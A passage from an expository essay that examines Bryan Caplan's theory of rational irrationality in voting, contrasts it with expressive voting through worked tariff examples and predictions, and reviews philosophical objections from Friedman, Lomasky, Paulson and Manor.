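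Altruism is a problem for this argument. The second voter would never pay more than a cent per unit of bias. A mild altruist with the same tastes faces a price of about $1, so he would have no bias at all. Caplan holds that voters are mostly unselfish, so the argument works only if voters enjoy their beliefs much more than near-neoclassical demand requires, or if their concern for strangers doesn't make them more careful about the facts.

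People may well enjoy some irrational beliefs enough to keep them even when it leaves them worse off, as Murphy (2016) argues in *The willingness-to-pay for Caplanian irrationality*. Murphy's examples include paying extra for local or "fair trade" goods, using local currencies and failing to vaccinate children. The fair-trade example is weak, since a buyer may simply want to help farmers and have no false belief. Vaccination is a better example, because the parents' own child bears part of the risk. If Murphy is right, shoppers and voters differ only in degree, and Caplan's voters can remain biased even if they care somewhat about strangers.

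### Rationality on standby

The model seems to require a strange mental process, in which people work out the truth, compare the pleasure of denying it with the cost, and then forget what they knew. Caplan thinks that even this version is less absurd than it sounds, and cites George Orwell's "doublethink", the ability to accept two contradictory beliefs at once. But he prefers a milder version with five steps:

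1. People are rational about subjects on which they have no emotional attachment to an answer.
2. On subjects where they do have one, they keep a lookout for questions on which a false belief would cost them a lot.
3. If it would cost them little, they "go with the flow" and believe whatever feels best.
4. If it would cost them a lot, they think harder and try to be more objective.
5. They weigh the distress of giving up comforting illusions against the cost of keeping them.

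Caplan stresses that these steps are usually tacit. Drivers don't consciously think about unlocking the car before getting in, but anyone who sees one tug at a locked door can tell which step is missing. Similarly, the tariff voter's rationality only has to be on "standby", ready to engage when a mistake becomes dangerous. The voter need not have known the truth and then suppressed it.

The second step looks circular, because it is hard for people to know that a false belief would harm them without suspecting that it is false. This is a real difficulty for the surgeon, who needs some idea of what alcohol does to his hands. The voter only needs to know that one vote makes little difference.

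Caplan cites poll taxes, which required citizens to pay to vote, as evidence that people sense how unlikely their vote is to decide an election. These taxes significantly reduced turnout, even though Americans may say that every vote matters. He guesses that a tax of a couple of hundred dollars would cut turnout in a presidential election from 50% to 5%. This is useful evidence against taking people's words at face value, as Friedman did with his polls. But it is weak evidence of how small people think p is. A selfish voter with $1,000 at stake would refuse to pay $200 even if they put the chance of deciding the election at 1 in 10. In the worked example, a voter who believed the odds were that high would have no bias at all.

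### Students, Stalin's physicists and bets

Caplan illustrates standby rationality with cases from many fields, but grants that they cannot prove him right. The cases can show that people talk or act differently when their own mistakes start to harm them. Showing that their beliefs also changed is much harder, because nobody recorded what they privately thought before and after.

Caplan's most familiar case is his own students, many of whom not only disbelieve him but get angry when he teaches that pushing up wages increases unemployment. Yet when they apply for jobs and have to state their salary requirements, they don't ask for a million dollars. Caplan considers whether they understood the point all along, but asks why they would then get angry at a professor for saying so. He concludes that they were in denial until their own careers were at stake.

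A simpler explanation may be that students hold two compatible opinions all the time. A student can know that an employer will turn down an applicant who asks for far more than the others, and still doubt that higher wages across the whole economy would cost jobs. Caplan would have a stronger case if students also changed their minds about the economy when they filled in the form.

Stalin's case avoids this problem because he faced similar objections to two sciences. Marxist philosophers rejected genetics as a bourgeois invention, and they rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as contrary to Lenin's materialism. Stalin adopted the views of Trofim Lysenko, a quack who opposed genetics, as official doctrine, and thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their jobs. Lysenko's imitators tried to start a similar purge in physics, but the conference where it was to begin never took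 place. Caplan's source, the historian David Holloway, writes that Lavrentiy Beria, the political head of the Soviet atomic project, asked its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, whether the new physics was really anti-materialist. Kurchatov replied that if they rejected relativity and quantum mechanics, they would have to reject the bomb too.

Stalin had the power to decide both questions, so p was close to 1 each time, but a mistake about physics would have done him more personal harm. Bad biology damaged Soviet farming, but he had already survived decades of hunger among his people, whereas bad physics would have left him without nuclear weapons. He also dropped other doctrines for the atomic project, rewarding its leading scientists with cars and country houses although Marxism discouraged material incentives.

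This fits Caplan's model well, but the evidence is about what Stalin permitted rather than what he believed. Holloway writes only that Beria "may have asked" Stalin to call off the conference. Stalin may have still thought relativity was bad philosophy but left useful physicists alone, or he may never have cared about the philosophy. Caplan finds it more plausible that Stalin was a fairly sincere Marxist who became more objective when his power was at risk, and says that most of Stalin's biographers see him as sincere.

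Suppose someone insists that poverty in the Third World is sure to get worse over the next decade, and a listener offers to bet against it if the speaker will give ten-to-one odds. Most people refuse. Caplan accepts that some of them never meant what they said, but he thinks that many did and that the offer made them reconsider, because with money at risk they realised how little they had examined the belief.

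Refusing a bet doesn't reveal much about belief, however. Giving ten-to-one odds pays on average only if the speaker is more than 91% sure, so someone who has been 80% sure all along should refuse. The speaker may also dislike gambling or hate to profit from poverty. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines the last problem in general form. How much a person values the winnings can depend on which outcome occurs, so choices between bets do not by themselves identify what the person believes. Even a perfect bet would make irrationality cost money, so a more accurate answer could still mean either that the speaker changed their mind or that they admitted what they already believed.

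All three cases also fit an explanation that does not assume people prefer some beliefs to others. According to *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance*, a critique of Caplan's book, voters support harmful policies out of ignorance they did not choose. People learn a lot about salaries when they look for work but very little about the effects of tariffs from voting. The critique also takes Caplan to mean that voters knowingly support bad policies, but his five steps do not require this. Philosophers have raised related objections about whether anyone can rationally hold a false belief.

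### Tired of searching, or avoiding the truth

Rational ignorance and rational irrationality arise from the same weak incentives. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 288*, Caplan says that these give voters little reason to acquire information or to be intellectually honest about the information they have. The rationally ignorant voter tires of searching for the truth and stops, while the rationally irrational voter avoids the truth. Caplan objects that ignorance cannot explain errors that people share and hold with confidence, and *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001) extends this objection to religion.

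The difference matters because random errors cancel out in a large electorate. The economist Donald Wittman had criticised theories of political failure for relying on an unstated assumption that voters are irrational. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Irrationality and the Microfoundations of Political Failure*, accepts that the theories need this assumption and defends it. He argues that if the individual voter loses nothing by being irrational, the usual accounts of wasteful local spending, lobbying for privileges and failed economic reform still hold.

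Ignorant voters could also protect themselves by being suspicious. Someone who knows nothing about cars is wary of a used-car dealer, and a voter who knows nothing about a proposed programme could follow the rule "when in doubt, vote no". In the encyclopedia entries, Caplan observes that voters rarely do this, and suggests that in a sense they want to be fooled. Their lack of suspicion is some evidence for this, but voters who don't realise how little they know would be just as trusting.

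People's reactions to free information are a better way to tell the two theories apart. Someone who has only given up searching should welcome it, while someone protecting a belief may refuse it. Bénabou and Tirole point to people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV who turn down a free, accurate and anonymous test. They also treat anger as a sign that someone is protecting a belief, because a person who is only uninformed or bad at reasoning has no reason to resent new evidence. They cite research by Dan Kahan and colleagues on people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy. These people were less likely than others to explain away evidence on neutral questions, but more likely to do so on climate change and gun control. If the only problem were a lack of information or ability, they should have done better on both kinds of question.

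The medical tests show that people sometimes avoid the truth even when learning it would take no money or effort, and even when they have a great deal to lose by not knowing, as someone with untreated HIV does. This supports Murphy's view that the demand for irrationality extends well beyond politics, and it counts against the near-neoclassical picture of people who see clearly whenever their own welfare is at stake. Caplan's model can accommodate these people as having an unusually strong preference for a comforting belief. But as Caplan acknowledges in the 2000 paper, evidence of a bias that grew as the reward for accuracy rose would be inconsistent with his theory.

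## What each model says voters know, and what follows from it

Someone who supports the tariff because the vote feels good and someone who supports it because the belief feels good cast the same ballot at the same expected cost, but they disagree about what the tariff will do. In Caplan's illustration, the expressive protectionist thinks, "Sure, protectionism makes Americans poorer", but doesn't care as long as he can wave the flag. The rationally irrational protectionist sincerely thinks that protectionism makes Americans richer, and he rejects economists' argument that countries gain by specialising in what they produce relatively cheaply. Caplan calls this second voter irrational, but Lomasky (2008) disputes that label in *Swing and a myth*.

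An expressive protectionist in this sense votes for a tariff but would reject it if the choice were his alone. A voter who admits that tariffs cost money is not necessarily expressive. He may be willing to lose $1,000 to keep steelworkers in their jobs, and would choose the tariff even if he had the deciding vote.

### Can a policy feel good if its supporters know it does harm?

Caplan thinks sincere believers are much more common than voters who support a policy they know is harmful. He writes that few protectionists see their policies as economically harmful, and that if they did, supporting those policies would no longer feel good. Surveys could test the first claim. The second is an objection to the rule E > pD, in which E, the pleasure of voting for the tariff, stays the same whatever the voter believes. Caplan in effect makes E depend on believing that the tariff works.

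Learning the truth would change a selfish voter's vote only if it destroyed nearly all of the pleasure of voting for the tariff. Suppose that pleasure is worth $2 to someone who believes in the tariff, and learning the truth removes 99% of it. The remaining two cents are still 200 times the expected cost of the vote. For a mild altruist, the expected cost is about $1, so losing just over half of the pleasure would be enough to change the vote. Caplan's argument is therefore much stronger for voters who care about their country than for those who don't, unless knowing the truth also makes it satisfying to vote no.

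Many people support wasteful subsidies from which they gain nothing. Hamlin and Jennings suggest that these voters may prefer subsidies to plain cash payments because cash makes the cost easier to see. They offer this as a point in favour of expressive voting, but it helps Caplan's case, because voters who knew the cost and didn't care about it would have no reason to mind seeing it. If the suggestion is right, part of the pleasure of supporting a subsidy depends on not looking closely at its cost.

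The idea that voters knowingly support harmful policies is most plausible when their motive is hostility. Caplan quotes Brennan and Lomasky on the shopkeeper who refuses to serve black customers and loses their business, and on the antisemite who won't work with Jews and has fewer jobs to choose from. Both can express the same hatred at the ballot box without noticeable personal loss. Such voters don't need to believe falsely that the policy brings prosperity, because they want to hurt the other group. Supporting a tariff out of solidarity is different, because it is hard to feel generous towards workers while believing that the tariff makes them poorer.

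Caplan's main example is Brennan and Lomasky's war referendum, in which voters choose a war that none of them would start alone. He grants that the story is logically possible but finds it odd, because it requires hawks to admit to themselves that war will bring devastation and appeasement prosperity. He expects real hawks to insist that the soldiers will be home by Christmas and that appeasement is the greater danger, and he thinks most of them would mean it.

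Caplan illustrates this with a scene from *Gone with the Wind* (1939), set just before the American Civil War. Southern gentlemen agree that the Yankees will run from every battle and that one Southerner can beat twenty of them. Rhett Butler replies that the South doesn't have a single cannon factory, while the North has factories, shipyards, coal mines and a fleet that can close the Southern harbours. One man calls this treachery, and another refuses to listen. Caplan argues that the men sincerely overrate their army, and that they would struggle to stay enthusiastic about the war if they saw the odds as clearly as Butler does.

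A film scene is not evidence of how real voters think, and this one doesn't suit Caplan's theory as well as he suggests. The men are boasting at a party, which is close to the dinner-table talk that Brennan and Lomasky compare to voting. Some of them may also have to fight. One man's opinion won't start the war, but a man who volunteers because he expects an easy victory is risking his life on that belief. According to Caplan's theory, that danger should make him more careful about what he believes.

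George Orwell's remarks on the Spanish Civil War, which Caplan also quotes, are more useful because they describe real people. Orwell wrote that atrocities were "believed in or disbelieved in solely on grounds of political predilection". If people had picked a side only for the pleasure of supporting it, both sides could still have agreed about who had committed which crimes. Caplan similarly says that people start with strong feelings about the death penalty and infer from them whether it deters murder. But Orwell could only observe what people said, and they might have said it to support their side without believing it.

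Brennan and Lomasky also doubted their example, writing that the assumption of rational voters "seems particularly strained" in the case of war. Caplan reads this as a doubt about whether the example fits their model, so the distinction between expressive preferences and irrational beliefs still holds.

### Fitting both models at once

Caplan says the two theories are not mutually exclusive. One person can think that protectionism leads to prosperity and also not care whether it does. He compares this to people who said both that President Bill Clinton had not had sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky and that they didn't care if he had.

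People might support a tariff because doing so feels good, and take extra comfort in believing that it works. Asked about tariffs, they would give the answer that rational irrationality predicts, but learning the truth would not change their vote. So even if every protectionist sincerely believed that tariffs work, that would not prove that the belief explains the vote.

Voters may also hold a false belief for reasons outside politics. Hamlin and Jennings describe George Akerlof's argument about free-riders, people who enjoy something without contributing their share. To avoid feeling guilty, free-riders persuade themselves that the arrangement is justified, and later they vote against reforming it. They sincerely believe it is justified, but they hold the belief to excuse their everyday behaviour, so they might keep it even if they had the deciding vote.

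### Six predictions

The predictions are easiest to see in two pure cases, where both voters are selfish and would each lose $1,000 from the tariff. The expressive voter knows this, while the rationally irrational voter believes the tariff will make people richer.

| Situation | Expressive voter | Rationally irrational voter | Do the models agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private belief about the tariff | It makes people poorer | It makes people richer | No |
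| Payment for an accurate answer | Gives the true answer if the payment is worth more than cheering; still votes yes | Becomes more accurate as the payment rises; votes no while the new belief lasts | On the answer, but not on the later vote |
| Free information | Accepts it and votes yes | Usually dismisses it and votes yes; votes no if convinced | Usually on the vote, but not on the belief |
| Costly information | Doesn't look for it, but has no reason to avoid it | Doesn't look for it, and may give up money to avoid it | On not looking for it |
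| Having the deciding vote | Votes no, with the same belief as before | Thinks harder, stops believing in the tariff and votes no | On the vote |
| Seeing the tariff fail | Is not surprised and votes yes again | Explains the failure away and votes yes again, or admits it and votes no | Often on the vote, but not on the explanation |

Payment should make both voters' answers more accurate. The expressive voter already knows the truth, but may enjoy cheering for the tariff in a survey until the payment is worth more than the enjoyment. For the rationally irrational voter, the payment raises the price of bias. Suppose again that a bias of x gives 10x − 5x² dollars of pleasure, and that the survey pays m dollars for a perfectly accurate answer but takes off mx dollars for bias. The voter then chooses

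x = 1 − 100p − m/10,

or zero if that is negative. In a national referendum 100p is almost zero, so a payment of $1 lowers the bias to 0.9, $5 lowers it to 0.5 and $10 removes it. A voter who gets a thousandth as much pleasure from bias would become accurate for about a cent. These sums are tiny, but even $1 is 10,000 times the expected cost of a wrong vote.

The two differ more clearly in how they vote afterwards. The expressive voter takes the money and still supports the tariff. The rationally irrational voter should turn against it, at least for a while. This change may not last until election day, because once the survey is over, returning to the old belief has almost no consequences for the voter.

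A correct answer doesn't always show what someone believes. Caplan observes that economics students learn the material for the final exam, but only a fraction are convinced by it. To get good grades, many learn what the examiner wants to hear, and participants in a survey that pays for correct answers could do the same.

Payment may also need time to work on Caplan's voter, whereas the expressive voter needs none because he already knows the answer. Caplan discusses Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's review of 74 experiments, in which paying people most often had no effect on their average performance. He replies that few experiments last more than a few hours, but people may take days or years to learn to think better about a subject. His reply is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to refute, since he can blame any failed test on a lack of time.

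Neither voter will study tariffs for an evening to save a hundredth of a cent. A researcher could tell them apart by offering each $1 to read a short, convincing report on the harm that tariffs do. The expressive voter should accept. A rationally irrational voter who gets $10 of pleasure from believing in tariffs should refuse if he suspects that the report would weaken his belief. If he doesn't suspect this, he may take the money and then dispute the report as he reads it.

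Since both voters reject the tariff when they have the deciding vote, an experimenter would also have to ask what they believed before and after getting it. Alternatively, the experimenter could give them the deciding vote without warning and allow no time to think. The expressive voter could still vote no at once, while the rationally irrational voter might not have time to see the mistake.

Caplan's example of the Jains, followers of an Indian religion, shows how hard it is to interpret a change in belief. One branch held that strict religious practice required going naked, as the prophet Mahavira had done. The other branch, in the colder north, decided that a garment was acceptable. The northerners could have dressed warmly and admitted breaking the rule, but they changed the rule instead. Caplan suggests that the cold made them examine the rule more critically. But the belief that clothes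 are allowed is also the pleasant one for someone who is cold, so the northerners may have been no more objective than the southerners.

The tariff's failure would not surprise the expressive voter, who expected to lose $1,000 and gets the same $2 of pleasure from voting for it again. The rationally irrational voter can either admit that he was wrong or blame foreign retaliation, greedy shopkeepers or a tariff that was too low. Making excuses harms him no more than holding the original belief did. Caplan notes that as socialism's failures mounted, many socialists refused to acknowledge even the famines that followed the forced collectivisation of farms. People who support such a policy for expressive reasons have no need to deny the famines, although they may do so in public to defend their side.

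All of this assumes an expressive voter who knows the facts, but Brennan and Lomasky's theory also covers people who have never asked what the tariff will do. They have no firm belief to protect, so they should readily accept information they are given and still vote yes. If they had the deciding vote, they would look into the matter, learn that tariffs do harm and vote no. In an experiment, that would look just like rational irrationality, because both the belief and the vote would change. The difference would have to show up before voters are given the deciding vote, when someone who had never thought about tariffs should be unsure what they do, while a rationally irrational voter should be confident and annoyed by anyone who disagrees.

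### Would information change anything?

Hamlin and Jennings think the effect of information might distinguish the two kinds of voting. They write that information might bring "a rapid and significant shift in the political equilibrium" if voting is both expressive and rationally irrational, but they expect the equilibrium to be "much more stable" if votes express preferences that people truly hold.

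The economist Eric Crampton doubts that Caplan would accept the prediction of a rapid shift. Crampton argues that if voters merely lacked information, they would not be openly hostile to information they disagree with, and the rise of economics blogs would quickly have led to much better policy.

Crampton's objection fits Caplan's model better than Hamlin and Jennings's prediction does. Caplan writes in his encyclopedia entry on the theory that people treat new evidence "more as a threat than an opportunity to learn". He imagines a study showing that governments could raise income tax rates as high as 90% before losing revenue. He thinks it would probably enrage conservatives who favour tax cuts, but doubts that many would change their minds.

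Neither of Crampton's pieces of evidence is very strong, though. Few voters read economics blogs, and those who do may already agree with economists, so the blogs could have left policy unchanged even if every reader was open-minded. Hostility is stronger evidence, but expressive voters may be hostile too, just as a football fan who knows his team is bad can still resent a stranger for saying so during the match.

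Hamlin and Jennings have a partial defence, because they write about the political equilibrium, not individual voters. In a close contest, policy can change quickly even when almost no one changes their mind. Suppose 520 people out of 1,000 support the tariff, and information changes the minds of 30 of them. The tariff then loses by 510 votes to 490, although 94% of its supporters ignored the information.

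Hamlin and Jennings's reasons for expecting a shift are less convincing. They compare rational irrationality to social pressure in Eastern Europe before 1989. Support for the regimes there collapsed because it had never been sincere, but Caplan's voters mean what they say, so they have no hidden opinion to reveal. The other half of the prediction is partly true by definition. They call a preference "true" if a person holds it with full information and after full consideration, so a preference that information could overturn would not qualify.

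To change a vote, information has to change what the person believes about the tariff and make that belief matter to the vote. Let a be the share of supporters who accept that the tariff does harm after learning the facts, and b the share of those who then change their vote. The share of supporters who switch is a × b. The figures below are invented.

| Type of supporter | Accept the information (a) | Then change their vote (b) | Switch sides (a × b) |
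|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally ignorant | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Expressive, had never asked | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Rationally irrational | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Rationally irrational and expressive | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

A researcher who counted only votes would find the same 4% for expressive and rationally irrational supporters. Expressive supporters accept the facts but don't use them when they vote, while rationally irrational supporters don't accept the facts but would vote on them if they did. Information should not change an expressive voter's belief or vote if that voter already knew the truth.

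To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure beliefs and votes in the same people. Even then, b is hard to interpret, because the few rationally irrational voters who accept the information are probably those who enjoyed the belief least, so they may be unusually ready to change sides.

Caplan's lecture notes *Expressive Voting* list cheap environmental remedies that voters dislike, such as adding lime to lakes that acid rain has damaged. He treats this dislike as expressive, since liming a lake is a poor way to show how much one cares about nature. But his own theory of rational irrationality could explain it too. Opponents who agree that liming works and still reject it are voting expressively, while those who insist that it can't work, whatever the evidence, look more like his rationally irrational voters.

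### Informing voters or changing what is at stake

Caplan is pessimistic about education under either theory. Reason's *Ars Gratia Libertatis* quotes him as saying that a good teacher could change some minds, but that even the best in the world would have limited success. Rationally irrational voters resist the lesson. In the lecture notes, he writes that "preaching" is unlikely to change expressive voters either, because they are already responding sensibly to their incentives.

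Under both theories, making the better policy more attractive should help. Caplan advises economics teachers to present their subject as a rebellious discovery, so that students enjoy believing what is true. He admits that the same techniques can spread errors. With expressive voters, a campaign wouldn't have to teach any economics. If voting for the tariff gives someone $2 worth of pleasure, a campaign that raises the pleasure of voting for free trade to $2.01 will win that person's vote. Hamlin and Jennings report what may be a real example of appealing to expressive voters. Jennings argued that parts of the 1998 Belfast Agreement, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland, were there mainly to stop voters from rejecting it in the referendum for expressive reasons.

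Making each vote more likely to decide the outcome should improve voting under both theories, but the electorate may have to be very small. The expressive voter with $2 of pleasure votes no only when p is above 1 in 500, and the rationally irrational voter with $10 only when it is above 1 in 100. By Ord's lower bound, p in an even race is at least one divided by the number of voters, so an electorate of fewer than 500 would be small enough for the first voter and fewer than 100 for the second. Larger electorates might also work, because p can be well above the bound when a very close result is almost certain. If p is near the bound, moving the decision from the nation to a town of 10,000 would change neither vote. Raising the personal stake is impractical in a national referendum. If p is one in ten million, the tariff would have to cost the expressive voter $20 million before the expected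 cost equalled $2 of pleasure.

A financial penalty for false beliefs would affect the two voters differently. Suppose everyone had to bet $20 on whether the tariff would raise or lower average incomes. The rationally irrational voter would have a reason to think carefully before betting, and might then vote based on the improved belief. The expressive voter would bet that the tariff would lower incomes and still vote for it.

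The remaining option is to let voters decide less. Caplan reasons that if people are rational as consumers but irrational as voters, society should rely more on markets and less on politics. If they were equally irrational in both roles, this argument for markets would fail. Expressive voting also supports relying more on markets, since shoppers pay for their own expressive choices. Hamlin and Jennings agree that some decisions need institutions in which individual choices have consequences, but they would also keep institutions that bring out useful forms of expression, such as choosing honest representatives.

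Electing representatives does raise p, because one vote counts for far more in a parliament of a few hundred than in a country of millions. But representatives want to be re-elected, and Hamlin and Jennings point out that this gives them a reason to appeal to voters' expressive concerns. A politician who knows that the tariff will do harm may vote for it to keep their seat, whether voters believe the tariff works or only enjoy supporting it.

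## Whether it can be rational to hold a false belief about policy

Several philosophers and political theorists deny that a belief's pleasantness and the small personal consequences of being wrong can lead anyone to believe in the tariff. Others accept that people do this but think "rational irrationality" is the wrong name for it. If the first group is right, finding many sincere protectionists would give Caplan's theory little support, because a simple mistake would explain their belief just as well.

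### Can people believe what they think is false?

Jeffrey Friedman, the political theorist who rejects rational ignorance, discusses Caplan's theory in *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He recalls a 2004 conference on the economist Peter Bauer, who taught that foreign aid does great harm. The economists there wondered why Scandinavian countries kept giving so much of it. One suggestion was that supporting aid felt good even to people who knew about the damage. Friedman asked whether anyone had translated Bauer into Swedish, Norwegian or Finnish, since Scandinavians might never have encountered an argument against aid.

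Friedman later argued more generally that every false belief is an honest mistake. To believe something is to think it true, so nobody needs an incentive to believe what they think is true, and no incentive can make them believe what they know is false. Caplan quotes this argument in Cato Unbound's *why not irrationality* (2006) and asks how Friedman would classify someone who hastily accepts conclusions he would like to be true and resists those he would like to be false. Such a person never believes what he knows is false, but he holds welcome ideas to a lower standard than unwelcome ones.

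Friedman doubts that most people have strict standards of reasoning to relax. He says that in two decades of editing scholars he has met only a handful of truly open-minded people. This only slightly weakens Caplan's argument, because people who are careless about everything can still be more careless about pleasant ideas, which is enough to create a bias. Friedman's other point is harder to answer. Even a careful reasoner has to hear an argument before weighing it, and many voters may never have heard the case against tariffs.

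In *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance*, Friedman and Stephen Bennett turned the objection into a dilemma. Voters may consciously accept harm to society in exchange for a pleasant ideology, but then they would have to know that the ideology is false. If they only behave as if they had made that trade, they are merely mistaken.

Caplan (2008), in *Reply to My Critics*, rejects both parts of this argument. A tariff cannot both enrich and impoverish the country, but a voter can believe that it does both. Most of a person's beliefs are out of mind at any moment, and incentives can affect which ones come to mind. For example, a believer in the mosque may think that dying in battle against the infidel would take him straight to paradise, but on the battlefield he remembers that it would end his life.

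Caplan argues that there are many degrees between a deliberate choice and an accident. A drunk driver chooses to drink and then to drive, even though he doesn't intend to crash. Harsher punishments can persuade people to drink less or stay at home. In the same way, people may jump to a conclusion they like or stop listening to a critic who upsets them, without planning to be wrong.

Caplan's drunk driver is a better example than his religious believer because it doesn't require contradictory beliefs. The believer may be consistent, since he can expect paradise and still be afraid of dying. But drivers know that alcohol is dangerous, so the comparison works only if voters have some warning that they may be wrong about tariffs. Caplan thinks they do, because every normal adult knows that children tend to adopt their parents' religion, and so knows that upbringing shapes beliefs. Voters could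 therefore study other views or stay undecided, and Caplan considers those who do neither negligent. By that standard, nearly everyone is negligent about nearly all their beliefs, including many that are true. The charge is fairer against people who know that economists disagree with them and refuse to hear why.

Bennett and Friedman also argue that shared errors do not establish irrationality. Ignorant people would make random errors only if the cultural and genetic influences on them were random too. If people learn from their culture to distrust foreigners, millions who have never thought about trade will tend to favour tariffs, whether or not they enjoy believing in them. This is a good objection, so Caplan cannot rely on the direction of voters' errors alone. He also needs evidence of the other symptoms he lists, such as dogmatism and emotion, or evidence that people turn away free information.

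Dogmatism is a separate problem for Caplan's model. Bennett and Friedman point out that the least informed voters are also the least ideological, while the most dogmatic people tend to know a lot about politics. Caplan concedes that extreme fanatics usually belong to the elite, and says only that his model does not rule this out. Bennett and Friedman's other example, Pakistani judges who banned interest payments, is a weaker objection. The judges' beliefs did affect policy, so p was high, but the price of irrationality also depends on D, and a bad ruling on interest may do the judge very little personal harm.

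### Rational belief and rational action

Lomasky disputes Caplan's terminology more than his psychology. Aylon Manor (2025), in *Rational irrationality: A conceptual defense*, explains that Lomasky's review separates theoretical rationality, which concerns beliefs, from practical rationality, which concerns actions. Improving one's beliefs takes time that could go to something else, so a practically rational person won't always put good beliefs first. Someone who doesn't study trade policy may be using their time sensibly. Lomasky concludes that such voters are rationally ignorant and that they use their votes to express attitudes, as he and Brennan had argued. He had already written in Cato Unbound that "this so-called irrationality makes good sense".

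A review from the Independent Institute similarly accuses Caplan of shifting between two meanings of "rational" without noticing. This is a little unfair, since Caplan distinguishes rational action from rational belief elsewhere, but the name he chose for the theory makes the two easy to confuse.

Much of this dispute is about words, because its participants could agree on every fact about a voter and still describe the voter differently. Suppose Maria, Tom and Ruth all support the tariff. Maria has never heard that tariffs make a country poorer. Tom knows that economists think so but has never looked into it. Ruth began reading an economist's article, felt insulted and threw it away. Bennett and Friedman would call all three mistaken. Lomasky would probably say that Tom has used his time well, and might say the same of Ruth. Caplan would call Ruth irrational, and Tom too if he is sure of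 his opinion.

It still matters how many voters resemble Maria, Tom or Ruth, because a short, clear leaflet might persuade Maria and perhaps Tom, but Ruth would throw it away. The choice of word also affects how harshly people judge voters. Caplan compares irrational voters to polluters. Poisoning the air may be in the polluter's interest, which explains the behaviour without excusing it.

Expressive voting faces a conceptual objection too. Jon Elster and Hélène Landemore, whom Caplan answers in the same article, compare buying a beer with buying altruism. A person can tell himself that he is buying the beer to quench his thirst, but not that he is voting generously to improve his self-image, because the vote improves it only if he thinks he is acting for others. People might deceive themselves about their motives, but Elster and Landemore suspect that the deception is convincing only if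 it involves a real sacrifice. Caplan replies that many people persuade themselves that voting against their own material interests is a major sacrifice, although they give up almost nothing by doing so. If Caplan is right, even a voter who knows exactly what the tariff will do may need a false belief about how much he is sacrificing in order to feel generous.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make the person ill but not kill them. If a perfect mind-reading machine detects the intention, the person receives the money without having to drink anything. But they know that once they have the money they will have no reason to drink, so it seems impossible for them to form the intention.

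In *The very idea of rational irrationality*, Paulson (2023) uses this puzzle to argue that Caplan's theory is incoherent. He takes the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's version, in which a scientist pays $100 to anyone who intends to jump out of a third-storey window. Intending to jump hurts nobody, so there seems to be a good reason to intend it but no good reason to do it. The rationally irrational voter is in a similar position. Believing in the tariff is worth $10 to him, the tariff would cost him $1,000, and he can have the belief without the tariff.

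Another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, offers the simple solution that intending to jump is irrational because people who intend to jump usually do. Suppose that nine out of ten of them jump, and that the injury is as bad as losing $10,000. The intention then has an expected cost of $9,000, far more than the $100 reward. This solution would not undermine Caplan's theory, because one voter's belief in the tariff has only a one in ten million chance of bringing it about.

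Paulson rejects it because it has people treating themselves like machines, predicting what they will do instead of deciding. Following Hieronymi, he holds that someone who intends to jump has already settled whether to jump. The only good reasons for the intention are therefore reasons for jumping, and the scientist's $100 is not one of them. Paulson thinks the same is true of believing that a policy is best, all things considered. Someone who believes this about the tariff is committed to the tariff and can be criticized for that commitment, however unlikely they are to cast the deciding vote.

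Paulson accepts that it can sometimes be practically rational to believe something against the evidence. A patient with a serious disease may be more likely to survive if she believes she will. Her belief is not about what to do, so it doesn't commit her to anything foolish. But if the scientist offered her $100 to believe that jumping was the best thing to do, she would face the original puzzle again. He says the same about believing that "we" should adopt a policy that would get us all thrown out of windows.

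Caplan can object that his voters never discover that the tariff is harmful, whereas the person at the window knows what a fall would do. Paulson replies that Caplan explains voters' beliefs by showing that they make sense, given what voters want and how little their votes matter. If so, a fully rational person with the same preferences should be able to do openly what voters do tacitly. But that person would have to think, "The tariff would leave us worse off, and I believe it is the best policy," which is incoherent.

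A fully rational person can still do something close to it by avoiding evidence. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the tariff works, and gets $10 of pleasure as long as she is at least 80% sure. Someone offers her a free report on tariffs. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it will make her certain the tariff works and a 20% chance that it will leave her only 50% sure. On average, reading it would leave her confidence at 90%, but it would cut the expected value of her pleasure from $10 to $8. Voting more wisely is worth at most a hundredth of a cent to her, so she turns the report down. She can explain this decision without contradicting herself.

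Her belief is not biased, though, because she is still 90% sure, which is what her evidence supported. To become as biased as Caplan's voters, she would have to grow more confident than her evidence allows, for instance by forgetting that she had looked at only one side. Paulson is therefore right that a perfectly rational person could not knowingly hold the kind of belief Caplan describes. This is less of a problem for explaining real voters, who forget what they have avoided reading.

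Paulson thinks the right explanation is an error theory, in which the false belief is an unfortunate by-product of a sensible decision not to investigate. He allows that such a theory could keep much of what Caplan says about the burden of inquiry. It would then make many of the same predictions as Caplan's. The two theories would differ when someone gives up money to avoid information, because people don't pay to protect a by-product.

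### A policy that the voter cannot enact

Manor answers Paulson in the journal *Rationality and Society*. He accepts Paulson's verdicts on the window and the disease, but argues that believing in a policy is more like believing that one will recover, partly because a voter can't enact a policy. He changes the scientist's offer by putting the window at the summit of Mount Everest or in a secure part of Fort Knox, or by supposing that the person's legs are paralysed. Believing that one should jump then no longer seems to commit one to anything. Similarly, believing "I should build a house" commits a person to act in a way that believing "we should build more housing" does not.

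Paulson might reply that this just restates Kolodny's appeal to probability. Manor answers with the example of an intelligent North Korean who could be imprisoned or killed for holding accurate political beliefs. If the chance of affecting policy is irrelevant, this person is irrational to adopt the party's views. Paulson could make an exception for countries without real elections, but he would then have to say how much influence a person needs before a belief becomes a commitment. The threshold can't be any influence at all, because even a North Korean who writes down a policy idea, shreds the paper and throws it away has a tiny chance of influencing the government. Someone might piece the paper together and show it to the leader.

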